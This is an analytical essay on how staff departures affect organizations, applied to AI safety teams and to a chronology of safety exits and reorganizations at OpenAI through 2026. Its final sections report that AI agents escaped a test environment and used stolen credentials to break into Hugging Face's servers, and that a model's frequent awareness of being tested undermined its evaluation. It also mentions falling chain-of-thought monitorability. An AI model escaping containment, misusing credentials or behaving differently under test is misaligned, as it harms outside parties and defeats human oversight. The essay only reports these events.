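In 2017, US employers recorded 43 separations for every 100 jobs, and retailers recorded 53. Departures at this rate are routine, which is a reason to doubt that a typical one does much harm. The studies of sudden deaths and dismissals cannot show whether it does, because the people and the ways they left were so unusual.

### The average across organizations

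Meta-analyses of turnover combine the results of many studies into one estimate, usually an average correlation between organizations' turnover rates and their performance. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance falls in a straight line as turnover rises, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

Three meta-analyses of turnover appeared in 2013. Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, combined 48 samples and found an average correlation of only −0.03 between turnover and performance. Park and Shaw used 110 samples and found −0.15. The results may differ partly because the meta-analyses drew on different studies. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016), in *Collective turnover*, found that only 29 studies were in all three and more than 90 were in only one. Their own, larger analysis covered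 159 studies, 121 of which measured performance, and found an average correlation of −0.04.

An organization's turnover rate alone predicts very little about its performance. At a correlation of −0.04, an organization whose turnover is one standard deviation above average is expected to perform 0.04 standard deviations below average. Turnover then accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance, and even at −0.15 it accounts for only about 2 percent.

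The average depends on the kind of exit. Park and Shaw found a correlation of −0.15 for resignations and −0.17 for layoffs, but −0.01 for dismissals. A likely reason is that employers mostly dismiss people who are doing badly, so the gain from replacing them roughly offsets the lost experience. The 2016 analysis shows how much the average also depends on the measure of performance and on who leaves:

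| Measure or group | Average correlation with turnover |
| --- | --- |
| Financial performance | −0.03 |
| Efficiency | −0.11 |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 |
| Service quality | −0.22 |
| Innovation | −0.23 |
| Staff who are not supervisors | −0.05 |
| Managers | −0.14 |

The effect is weakest on profit, which depends on many things besides staff, and stronger on results more directly tied to the work. The figure for innovation is the most surprising, because many theorists expect turnover to bring in new ideas.

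The effects of industry and organization size are less consistent. In 2013 the correlation was strongest in manufacturing and transport, at −0.07, but in the larger analysis it was strongest in hospitals and in samples that mixed several industries, at −0.09. Retail showed no significant relation. Galan's review suggested that turnover harms small organizations more, and Park and Shaw found a weaker relation in large ones. But the 2013 analysis by Hancock and colleagues found the strongest relation in midsize organizations, and the 2016 analysis found no reliable difference by size.

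Even the small average relation between turnover and performance may overstate the harm. In the 2016 analysis, the relation was significant only in studies whose researchers had predicted it, and Hancock and colleagues worry that some researchers wrote their predictions after seeing the results. Studies that followed organizations over time, which can better separate cause from coincidence, found no significant relation on average. But studies that measured performance some time after turnover found a stronger relation (−0.17), which would happen if the damage takes time to appear.

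### Is moderate turnover best?

Performance might be highest at moderate turnover, because an organization that nobody leaves keeps its weakest performers and pays more and more for long service, while one that loses most of its staff every year has few people left to teach newcomers. A graph of performance against turnover would then look like an upside-down U.

To test this, Hancock and colleagues collected data from 35 studies and added a squared term for turnover, which allows the relation to curve. The squared term had an average correlation of 0.004 with performance. A positive squared term normally bends a curve upward, which would mean that each extra departure does a little less harm as turnover rises. That curve would have no peak at a moderate rate, so it doesn't fit their interpretation of the result as an upside-down U. The term is also too small to matter much to a manager in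 either direction.

Park and Shaw inferred a curve indirectly, from differences between samples with high and low average turnover. Some single studies have found a curve, including Wynen and colleagues' study of a public agency. A best turnover rate may well exist for a particular kind of work, but the meta-analyses do not establish a general one. They could hardly do so without data on who left, since losing a tenth of the staff can be good or bad depending on who leaves.

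### What the average leaves out

For a small expert team, the average correlation is useful mainly because it shows that a high turnover rate is weak evidence of trouble. A company's rate alone therefore does little to support a critic's case.

It is a much worse guide to what happens when a particular expert leaves. As in the ambulance data, a turnover rate treats all leavers alike, and a large company's overall results can hide the loss of a few experts. If a company of 3,000 people loses 300 in a year, its turnover rate is 10% whether or not those 300 include the only two people who understand its most important safety tests, and its profit will probably be the same too.

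The findings on managers and innovation are closer to an expert team's situation, and they are among the more negative. But they are also averages, and a correlation cannot show whether the departures or the poor results came first.

### What an ordinary resignation costs

Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, found a way to tell whether departures cause poor performance or follow from it. They studied 118 menswear stores from one company in China, mostly in Guangdong province, with two to seven sales staff each. The company did not lay off or dismiss sales staff unless it closed a store, so all 186 departures in 2015 and 2016 were resignations. Staff had to give two weeks' notice, and nearly all did, because the company could otherwise withhold pay.

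A fall in sales after an employee gives notice cannot have caused the resignation, so it is either a result of the coming departure or a coincidence. Kuhn and Yu had daily sales figures, so they could see when a loss began and ended. They compared each store's sales with its own sales when nobody was coming or going, and allowed for seasons, weekdays and holidays.

Sales fell by about 17 percent in the four days around a worker's notice, which Kuhn and Yu attribute to colleagues spending time finding a replacement. They fell by about 21 percent in the worker's last four days, probably because the worker, and to some extent colleagues, made less effort. They were about 22 percent lower for the two days after the departure, with no significant loss for the rest of the month.

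The losses were short-lived largely because the company used the notice period well. In 40 percent of cases the replacement started before the leaver had gone, and in another 17 percent the replacement started the next day. Temporary staff, who often already knew the shop, covered a further 18 percent. Only a quarter of departures left a store short of staff. Sales in those stores fell by about a third in the first six days but were back to normal by the second week, even with one person fewer.

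A departure cost the company about 63 days of the employee's wages in total. Reducing turnover by a tenth would have paid for a wage rise of only 0.6 percent. Kuhn and Yu calculated that the company would have been better off if everyone whose productivity was more than 2.3 percent below average had resigned.

This is the best evidence that organizations can keep the harm from ordinary turnover small. But, as in the research on inventors, output fell when the people working together changed. Sales dropped by about a third for roughly a week even when a replacement started the day after the leaver's last day, so that the store was never short of staff. Adding someone who had worked for the company before also lowered the team's sales for a while. Kuhn and Yu conclude that colleagues need time to learn to work with a new person, whatever that person already knows. The shop staff needed about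 a week, whereas the inventors who lost a partner were still worse off eight years later.

The study also covered only the 30 days on either side of a departure, which limits what it could find. A month is probably long enough to notice a loss in a shop that sells about 11 items a day, but it usually isn't in research. The losses among the life scientists' coauthors, for example, took years to become clear.

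### How newcomers can improve what an organization knows

The argument that turnover can help an organization, rather than just do it little harm, comes mainly from a computer simulation by the organizational theorist James March. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploitation, which means refining what an organization already does, from exploration, which means trying new possibilities. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organizations that learn from experience tend to do too much of it.

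The simulation represents an organization's shared beliefs as a "code", which can stand for its rules, habits and accepted truths. It works as follows:

1. The world consists of 30 questions, each with one right answer out of two.
2. The organization has 50 members. On each question, a member starts with the right answer, the wrong answer or no opinion, each with the same probability. The code starts with no opinion on anything.
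3. In each round, a member whose answer differs from the code's adopts the code's answer with probability p₁. This is the speed of socialization.
4. In the same round, the code can change to match its betters, the members who have more right answers overall than it has. If most of them disagree with it on a question, it adopts their answer with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here p₂ is the speed at which the code learns, and k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who do not.

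For example, suppose eleven members are right on more questions than the code, and on one question seven of them disagree with it and four agree. Then k is 7 − 4 = 3. If p₂ is 0.5, the code's answer changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. With a margin of one person, the probability would be 50 percent.

Nobody in the model can check an answer against the world, and members influence each other only through the code. Eventually all members agree with the code, and learning stops because the code can learn only from people who differ from it. Any errors left in it are then permanent. When members adopt the code quickly, this happens sooner and leaves more errors. The organization's final knowledge is greatest, by a wide margin, when members adopt the code slowly and the code learns from them quickly.

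March then added turnover. In each round, every member has a certain chance of being replaced by a new member with random answers. This always lowers the members' average knowledge, because people who have been there longer know more. When members learn slowly from the code, turnover also makes the code worse, because they leave before they have absorbed much. When they learn quickly, a moderate amount of turnover improves the code, because there is always someone who does not yet agree with everyone else.

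The case for turnover is strongest when the world changes. In March's model, each right answer had a 2 percent chance of reversing in every round. Without turnover, the organization's code improved for a while and then got steadily worse until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody held the answers that had become correct. When each member had a 10 percent chance of leaving in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. A round does not correspond to any length of time, so the 10 percent figure should not be read as a recommended annual turnover rate.

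Newcomers in the simulation are chosen at random and know less on average than the people they replace. They help only because a few happen to be right where the code is wrong. March points out that hiring people who already think like the organization would greatly reduce the benefit. Employers often look for such people because they settle in faster.

The model leaves out most of the ways a departure does harm. Someone who leaves takes away only their own answers, and the code remains complete. There are no vacancies, training takes up nobody's time, and no skill depends on two people working together. So the simulation shows how newcomers can help, but not whether that help outweighs the loss of tacit knowledge or team-specific capital, because its members have neither.

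The fourth step also assumes that the organization can recognize which members know more than it does. A sales team or a chess club can tell from results, but this is much harder in safety work, which gives so little feedback. A newcomer who correctly doubts an accepted test may look the same as one who has misunderstood it, in which case the team will lose much of the benefit of hiring a sceptic.

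*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more realistic features to March's simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helps when socialization is fast. It found a large benefit from letting members experiment freely, up to a point. Experimentation also adds variety, without anyone having to leave.

### Renewal after a star has gone

Eminent researchers can hold a field back as well as lead it. Azoulay and Graff Zivin, two of the economists who measured how a star's death harms close collaborators, later worked with Christian Fons-Rosen to study its effect on the star's whole field. Collaborators published less in the field after the death, but scientists who had never worked with the star published considerably more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to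 challenge the star's position while the star was alive.

The gain went to the field. A university that lost the star did not necessarily employ any of the outsiders, and the same would be true of a company. An employer can benefit in this way only if it hires people with different ideas or already has some who were waiting for an opening.

Something similar did happen inside small American biotechnology firms. Of 197 that employed star scientists, identified by how many patents they had and how often others cited them, 32 lost at least one star to another firm. In the three years after a departure, a firm's patents cited its own earlier patents about 14 percent less than at firms that had kept their stars. The share of its patent applications in fields where it had never patented before was about 22 percent higher.

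The effect depended on the star's role. Firms that lost a star involved in a large share of their patents did less in new fields than firms that lost a less dominant star, probably because few of the remaining scientists had research programmes of their own. Firms whose star had worked often and widely with colleagues moved further into new fields but made less use of their old work, so collaboration seems to have prepared colleagues to start something new more than to carry on the star's projects.

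These results are better evidence of a change in direction than of a change in quality. A firm that patents in an unfamiliar field may have found a better idea, or it may no longer be able to pursue the old one. Some firms may already have been changing direction, which could be why the star left. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, and its results suggested that firms with other signs of change were more likely to lose a star. The sample of firms that lost a star is also small.

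### What decides between harm and benefit

The shops and the simulation suggest that the supply of suitable replacements matters a great deal. The menswear company could find a capable salesperson within two weeks more often than not. A team that needs someone with rare skills may wait months, and it can't manage with one person fewer, as the sales staff did, if nobody else can do the job. Suitability also depends on what the team wants from a replacement. Someone who thinks like the rest of the team is productive sooner, but someone who thinks differently is more likely to notice the team's mistakes. A team that wants its mistakes noticed has to give the newcomer time to disagree before expecting them to conform.

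New people help more when the task is changing. If the work stays the same, most of what a veteran knows remains useful, and a newcomer's unfamiliar ideas are usually wrong. If it changes, some of the veteran's knowledge would have lost its value even if they had stayed. For example, losing an expert in a test that is no longer useful for newer AI models does less harm than losing someone who understands why tests fail. Few tasks change completely, though, and general judgement, such as knowing why tests fail, may become more valuable as particular methods go out of date.

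Exits also need to be few and spread out. In March's simulation, a 10 percent chance of leaving removes about five of the 50 members each round, and the rest still hold most of what the organization knows. The menswear study provides little evidence about group departures, because two people rarely left a store on the same day, and when they did, the study counted them as one departure. Yet departures tend to come together. In the 2016 meta-analysis, turnover had a correlation of 0.35 with other staff changes such as transfers and dismissals, far stronger than its relation with performance. Hancock and colleagues suggest that people who see colleagues find new jobs become more willing to look for one, though a common cause such as poor management would produce the same pattern.

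Suppose a team of eight loses four members over two years, one every six months, and each replacement starts at once and needs four months of a colleague's help. The team never has more than one newcomer to train, and seven people can do the training. If the same four members leave in a single month, the turnover rate over the two years is the same, but the four who remain have to train four newcomers while also doing the work of eight people.

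## What the research predicts for a small safety team

Another team of eight has very uneven experience. Two senior members, Ines and Marek, have each been there for 48 months, and six juniors have each been there for 12. The team is imaginary and its numbers are illustrative. If experience is measured in months worked, the team has 168 person-months, 96 from the seniors and 72 from the juniors. If both seniors resign, the team loses a quarter of its staff and 57 percent of its experience.

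### How long recovery takes

If the company immediately hires two people with no relevant experience and nobody forgets anything, the eight members together gain eight person-months of experience every month, so the team needs 12 months to make up the missing 96. If both posts stay empty for six months, recovery takes only slightly longer, at 13.5 months.

Good documents help more. If a quarter of the seniors' experience survives in notes, code and reports, the loss falls to 72 person-months, or 43 percent, and the team recovers in nine months. This estimate assumes the surviving quarter is permanent. That is simpler and more hopeful than David and Brachet's ambulance model, in which a company keeps losing what its leavers left behind. When Avelino and colleagues asked software developers what would soften the loss of a project's main developers, 36 answers named documentation and 15 named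 an active community, the next most common answer. But these were opinions, mostly from people whose project had not yet lost anyone.

Even after getting back to 168 person-months, the team would still be short of the 264 it would have had after a year if Ines and Marek had stayed.

The assumption that nobody forgets matters most. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* supports it, having found virtually no loss of knowledge over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. Benkard's estimate for aircraft production is much gloomier, with 4 percent of knowledge lost each month. At that rate, the team would need about 34 months to recover, because as it nears its old level it forgets almost seven of the eight person-months it gains each month. The rate is probably too high even for aircraft, so 34 months is best treated as an upper limit.

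*A Two Phase Longitudinal Model Of A Turnover Event*, a study of 524 branches of a US bank, provides a rough check on these figures. Branch performance dropped suddenly after someone left, then recovered gradually. Banking Exchange, a trade magazine, describes what appears to be the same research and says recovery from one employee's exit took about ten months. When a manager left, performance showed no statistically significant recovery within the period studied. Ines's and Marek's roles are closer to a manager's than a teller's, so 12 months may be optimistic even if nobody forgets anything.

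Person-months also leave out what people build up by working together. Eight people form 28 pairs, and 13 include Ines or Marek, so nearly half the team's working relationships are new once both are replaced. Among the inventors Jaravel and colleagues studied, such relationships took years to become fully productive.

### Which tasks nobody could take over

To know what the team can still do the following week, its lead needs a list of tasks naming who could do each one without help. The lead can infer little of this from the number of months.

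| Task | Who could do it alone |
| --- | --- |
| Run the standard evaluations | Dev, Farah |
| Sort monitoring alerts | Hugo, Keiko |
| Assemble the system card | Ines, Lena |
| Investigate incidents | Ines, Omar |
| Design new evaluations | Ines |
| Deal with outside evaluators | Ines |
| Judge ambiguous test results | Ines, Marek |
| Direct the main research project | Ines, Marek |
| Write the safety case | Marek |
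| Apply the risk framework before a release | Marek |

Ines has six of the ten tasks, the most of anyone. If Ines leaves, eight tasks still have an owner. If Marek leaves too, only four do, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is 2.

If Lena joined the calls with outside evaluators and learned to apply the risk framework, six tasks would have an owner after both seniors left, and the truck factor would rise to 3. Designing tests, judging odd results, directing the research and writing the safety case would still have no owner, and a junior would probably need longest to learn these four.

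The single number doesn't show which tasks would be lost. If only Marek left, eight tasks would still have an owner, but nobody could write a safety case or apply the risk framework. The list can also overstate the danger. Some developers told Avelino and colleagues that losing the author of a very stable file was no concern, since the file was unlikely to need changes. For the same reason, an evaluation the team no longer uses should not count.

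Outsiders rarely see such a list. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that David Robinson, who had just resigned, led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Knowing that he led the work doesn't establish whether a colleague could take it over.

### Six predictions and how to test them

If safety teams behave like the groups in the research, six things should happen after experienced members leave. Most of these effects should be at least partly visible from outside, in system cards, release dates, research papers and joint tests with other organizations.

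| Prediction | When to look | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated tasks, such as standard evaluations, survive | The next major release | The team fails to run tests it has documented and still wants to use, while its newer work goes on normally |
| Open-ended research slows among the leaver's close co-authors | From about a year later | Close co-authors produce as much as before, with no extra staff or resources |
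| Outside contacts that depended on one person lapse | The next joint project | A successor keeps the joint work going at the same pace |
| A second senior exit costs more if it comes soon after the first | The months after the second exit | Teams that lose two seniors together recover as fast as teams that lose them a year apart |
| Delays and omissions come first, and failures later | The first year | Serious mistakes appear while reports are still complete and on time |
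| The loss of a lead or founding member lasts longer than their person-months suggest | After the first year | The team does its hardest tasks as well as before within a year |

Several of these signs would also appear if managers had decided to spend less on safety. Timing can help distinguish a deliberate cut from a loss of knowledge, because a cut may start before the resignations and may have caused them. The kind of work affected also helps, because managers in a hurry to release a model have reason to cut any slow test, including a routine one, whereas a loss of knowledge should mostly harm work that needs judgement, not work with written steps. A company that stops running its standard tests soon after its experts leave is therefore more likely to have changed its priorities than to have forgotten how to run them.

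Ton and Huckman's findings suggest that repeated tasks will survive staff turnover, because turnover did no harm in the shops they studied if managers enforced the standards. But David and Brachet cite research showing that skills fade fastest in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, so a procedure that protects a team against departures may not protect it against long gaps between rounds of tests.

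The strongest evidence against a slowdown comes from *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), a study of inventors in Germany. When an inventor died, the output of collaborators who worked for the same employer did not fall. The study used employment and patent records of more than 150,000 inventors to identify 845 who died unexpectedly while working full-time, aged 60 or younger. It compared their collaborators from the previous ten years with the collaborators of similar inventors who had lived. Across all the surviving collaborators, output fell moderately and stayed lower, much as Jaravel and colleagues had found in the United States.

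Poege and colleagues attribute this to bargaining power. An employer that has lost an inventor wants the project to continue, and outsiders with similar knowledge are hard to find and slow to train, so the remaining collaborators can ask for more resources or better conditions. They were more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Both effects appeared before any difference in output, so the promotions were not simply a reward for productive work. The study did not directly observe extra resources or better conditions, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

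For Ines and Marek's juniors, the slowdown therefore depends on whether the company wants the work to continue. If it promotes one of them and protects the project's budget, research may hardly slow. If the seniors resigned because management had lost interest in the project, their colleagues gain little bargaining power and should see the full slowdown from losing two close partners.

**Outside contacts.** *With or Without You* studies how managers' exits from advertising agencies and their clients affect whether the two firms keep working together. It argues that exits disrupt these ties partly through what people have invested in a particular relationship, and partly through formal control. A written agreement between a company and an outside evaluator outlasts Ines. But only Ines knows which concerns the evaluator raises informally before putting them in a report, and the evaluator may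 hesitate to raise them with a stranger. The joint tests would probably continue on schedule at first, but with fewer early warnings between them, so counting joint projects could miss the damage.

In the bank branches, losing a manager and an employee together did significantly more harm than the two separate losses combined. The likely reason, according to LSE's *Companies face special challenges when employee departures pick up speed*, is that operations need a minimum number of people, and exits close together can push a group below it. In the example, losing both seniors at once cuts the team to 72 person-months. If Marek left a year after Ines, and the company filled each post immediately, the team would never fall below 120, and Marek would have had a year to teach Ines's tasks to others.

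One departure also makes another more likely. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Understanding how employee turnover unfolds* describes a study of 239 general managers who left units of a US retailer between 2012 and 2014. Their departures could lead to others, sometimes after a delay while colleagues worked out together what the exit meant for them. Layoffs have a stronger and more immediate effect than resignations, according to research described by REMI Network, a trade publisher. So a month without further departures after a lead resigns is weak evidence that the rest of the team will stay, and dissolving a team may drive out people the company had hoped to keep.

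According to research cited by David and Brachet, people lose speed before accuracy when their skills fade. Avelino and colleagues describe a similar order in software, where losing key people delays new releases and may eventually end the project. However, a safety team does not always control the release date. When the date is fixed, a team that needs more time has to leave something out, so a company that never postpones a launch should show more omissions than delays. Both signs are weak evidence without a comparison, since reports may also become later and less complete at companies that have lost nobody.

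Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, compared about 25,000 American startups that lost a member of their first-year team to a premature death with closely matched startups that did not. They defined founders as the owner or the highest-paid people. Losing a first-year employee who was not a founder cut both revenue and employment by about 6 percent, and the gap was still there ten years later. Firms that lost someone who had joined in the second year recovered within two to three years.

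Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to what early employees contribute to a firm, including its norms, routines and unwritten knowledge. Early employees mattered relatively more in smaller initial teams. In a safety team, their equivalents would be the people who chose its first tests and decided what counted as a worrying result. But a safety team can borrow routines and staff from other groups in its company, so the effect should be weaker than in a startup of the same size.

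### Where the analogy is weak

AI changes much faster than ambulance work or bank branches, so more of what the seniors know would soon have gone out of date anyway. If anything the team learned more than two years ago is now useless, Ines and Marek each take only 24 months of useful experience with them. The team then loses 40 percent of its useful experience instead of 57 percent, and regains its old level in six months. General judgement goes out of date more slowly, so the true loss would be between the two figures.

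Unlike most factory know-how, much safety research is public, so the share of knowledge that survives could be well above a quarter for alignment research. It is probably lower for safety cases and incident investigations, which depend on confidential details of particular models.

The supply of replacements differs by specialty. AI companies pay well, and a team can choose from many good machine learning engineers. But it may find only a handful of people who have written a safety case for an advanced AI model, and most of them already work for competitors. If both new hires brought 24 months of experience from elsewhere and half of it carried over, the team would recover in nine months instead of 12, the same gain as from the documents. The arithmetic also ignores any better ideas that newcomers bring. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019)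 found that outsiders brought such ideas to a field after a star scientist died.

The hardest problem is measuring what a safety team produces. Researchers can measure bank branches by their financial results and inventors by their patents, but a safety team's most valuable result may be a release that did not go ahead or a flaw caught in time, and outsiders seldom hear of either.

There are also very few teams to compare. *Collective turnover and unit performance* (Simón, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) followed 231 units of a clothing retailer in Spain for 36 months to test whether the timing of resignations changes the harm they do. By contrast, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they often reorganize their safety teams. The public record can therefore show whether events fit the predictions or clearly contradict them, but it cannot give a reliable estimate of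 how much harm a departure does.

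## Departures from OpenAI's safety teams and the work that followed

OpenAI probably has the longest public record of safety departures of any AI company, and its staff have published enough since those departures to test some of the predictions. The table lists the main exits and reorganizations.

| Date | Who left or moved | Work they held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign; OpenAI dissolves their team | Leading Superalignment |
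| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, reassigned | Leading Preparedness |
| By August 2024 | John Schulman and at least seven others | Research on the safety of future, more capable systems |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigns; OpenAI dissolves the AGI Readiness team | Advice on preparing for human-level AI |
| By April 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, reassigned | Leading Preparedness |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolves the seven-person Mission Alignment team | Keeping development true to the company's founding mission |
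| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke leaves; safety merges into research | Heading safety systems |
| July 2026 | Preparedness team (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | Assessing catastrophic risks |
| October 2026 | OpenAI dismisses Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Incident investigation, safety cases, alignment evaluations |
| October 2026 | David Robinson resigns | Safety reports and the Preparedness Framework |

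### The exits of 2024

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Lawfare, it publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike attributed his resignation to a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities (Fortune, 2024).

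Two members of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had left a month earlier. The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed them over an alleged leak, an account Aschenbrenner disputes. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over the alignment research but left in August, so the research lost its leadership twice in three months.

That month Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left besides Schulman: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that spring, told the magazine that about 16 people were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks), down from about 30. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and the count depends on whose work qualifies as AGI safety. But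 the named departures alone are a severe loss for a group of that size.

Miles Brundage resigned in October. He had led a team that worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for advanced AI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI absorbed the team into other teams. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, then resigned after almost three and a half years at the company, and Futurism reports that Brundage's exit prompted her to leave. This is the clearest public case at OpenAI of one departure leading to another.

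### Who runs Preparedness

Preparedness has changed leaders more often than any other part of OpenAI's safety work. Madry led it from its start in October 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other research nine months later. Candela took over, but had moved to a healthcare project by April 2025. OpenAI said then that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that reviews risk assessments, had been led for two months by Sandhini Agarwal, who also decided which protections were necessary. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as the new head of Preparedness in February 2026.

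A former employee complained to a journalist in 2025 that safety procedures were siloed, and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. This is one person's account, but it describes a group with poor transactive memory, which frequent changes of leader would make worse.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report, saying that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biological risk and cyber. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but no single team covers all the subjects. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical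 risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, specialists own separate subjects, but the accounts differ over whether they still form a team. For knowledge loss, it matters more whether the old routine has survived, with the specialists still meeting, challenging each other's results and writing one assessment together. If it hasn't, each subject still has its expert, but hardly anyone compares results across subjects, for example to check that a doubtful cyber result gets as much caution as a doubtful biology result. Jain might then be the only person in a position to do so.

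### Reorganizations in 2026

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, said the research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist, according to Tech Brew (2026). Achiam has since left OpenAI after almost nine years.

The same week, news emerged that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee and said the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false" (CNN, 2026).

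Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His work covered model alignment, rule-based reward systems for training, and Preparedness evaluations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety, with Jain as interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead. The merger could help keep knowledge, since researchers and safety staff under one manager have more reason to learn each other's work. It could also leave one person weighing safety tests against research deadlines.

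### The dismissals and resignation of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

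Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR in that inquiry. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed him along with Balesni, who had also worked on the inquiry, and Wang, who co-led the safety case programme. A week later the three described their work in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had also been investigating why chain-of-thought monitorability had fallen in OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and monitorability is how far people can detect bad behaviour by reading it. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and on an agreement between companies to preserve monitorability.

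OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company described a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

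The researchers' accounts are more detailed. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR, though he considered that communication his job. Wang said the company objected to her access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had reported accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter also denies that they were the source of a press report about less monitorable model designs.

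Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the dismissals were justified, but the way the three left ruled out a proper handover. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out. According to the letter, the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and the company was still writing its internal policies during the work. Korbak's successor therefore had no established procedure to follow. However, METR's published report preserves part of the knowledge outside the company.

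The loss was modest in person-months. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, and Korbak and Balesni joined after leading a position paper on monitorability that appeared that July. Together they had probably worked there about as long as Robinson had alone. Much of their expertise came from elsewhere. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI mainly lost their current work and their outside contacts.

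Robinson's resignation became public on 3 October with his Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. The essay argues that releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. It calls for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, as in nuclear power plants and busy airports.

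Robinson wrote in the essay that he had never met a colleague with experience of making planes fly safely or of running reactors without a meltdown. Better retention would not have supplied this knowledge, because OpenAI never had it. He also wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes to staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A team that busy would also struggle to spare experts for mentoring or overlap, the methods nuclear utilities use to pass on judgement.

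Robinson called himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". This is weak evidence of turnover, because OpenAI had a few hundred employees when he joined and has grown many times over. He would rank high in length of service even if nobody had left. Still, it means that few of his colleagues could remember why the company made a particular decision in 2023.

He may have begun to share out the work. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* that he was advertising for a safety transparency editor on 10 September. But anyone hired would have worked with him for a few weeks at most.

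### Safety reports and risk ratings

The prediction that repeated tasks survive departures fits the history of OpenAI's system cards fairly well. Robinson's 12 reports kept coming while the leaders of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness left or moved. The exceptions do not look like forgetting:

- OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card in August.
- It launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early February 2025. The card followed about three weeks later.
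- It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one.

In the third case, the company gave a reason unrelated to missing skills. In the first, the Washington Post reported that staff had to fit the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o into about a week. The model launched a day before Sutskever resigned, so the pressure on testing began before the best-known departures. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing models from months to days. All of this suggests that OpenAI knew how to run its tests but was in a hurry and gave its staff less time for them.

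Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but could not say whether the model was aligned. According to 华尔街见闻, Apollo said this was because the model was too often aware that it was being tested and because there was too little time for testing. More experienced staff at OpenAI would not have solved either problem by themselves, though a senior person with influence might have won Apollo more time.

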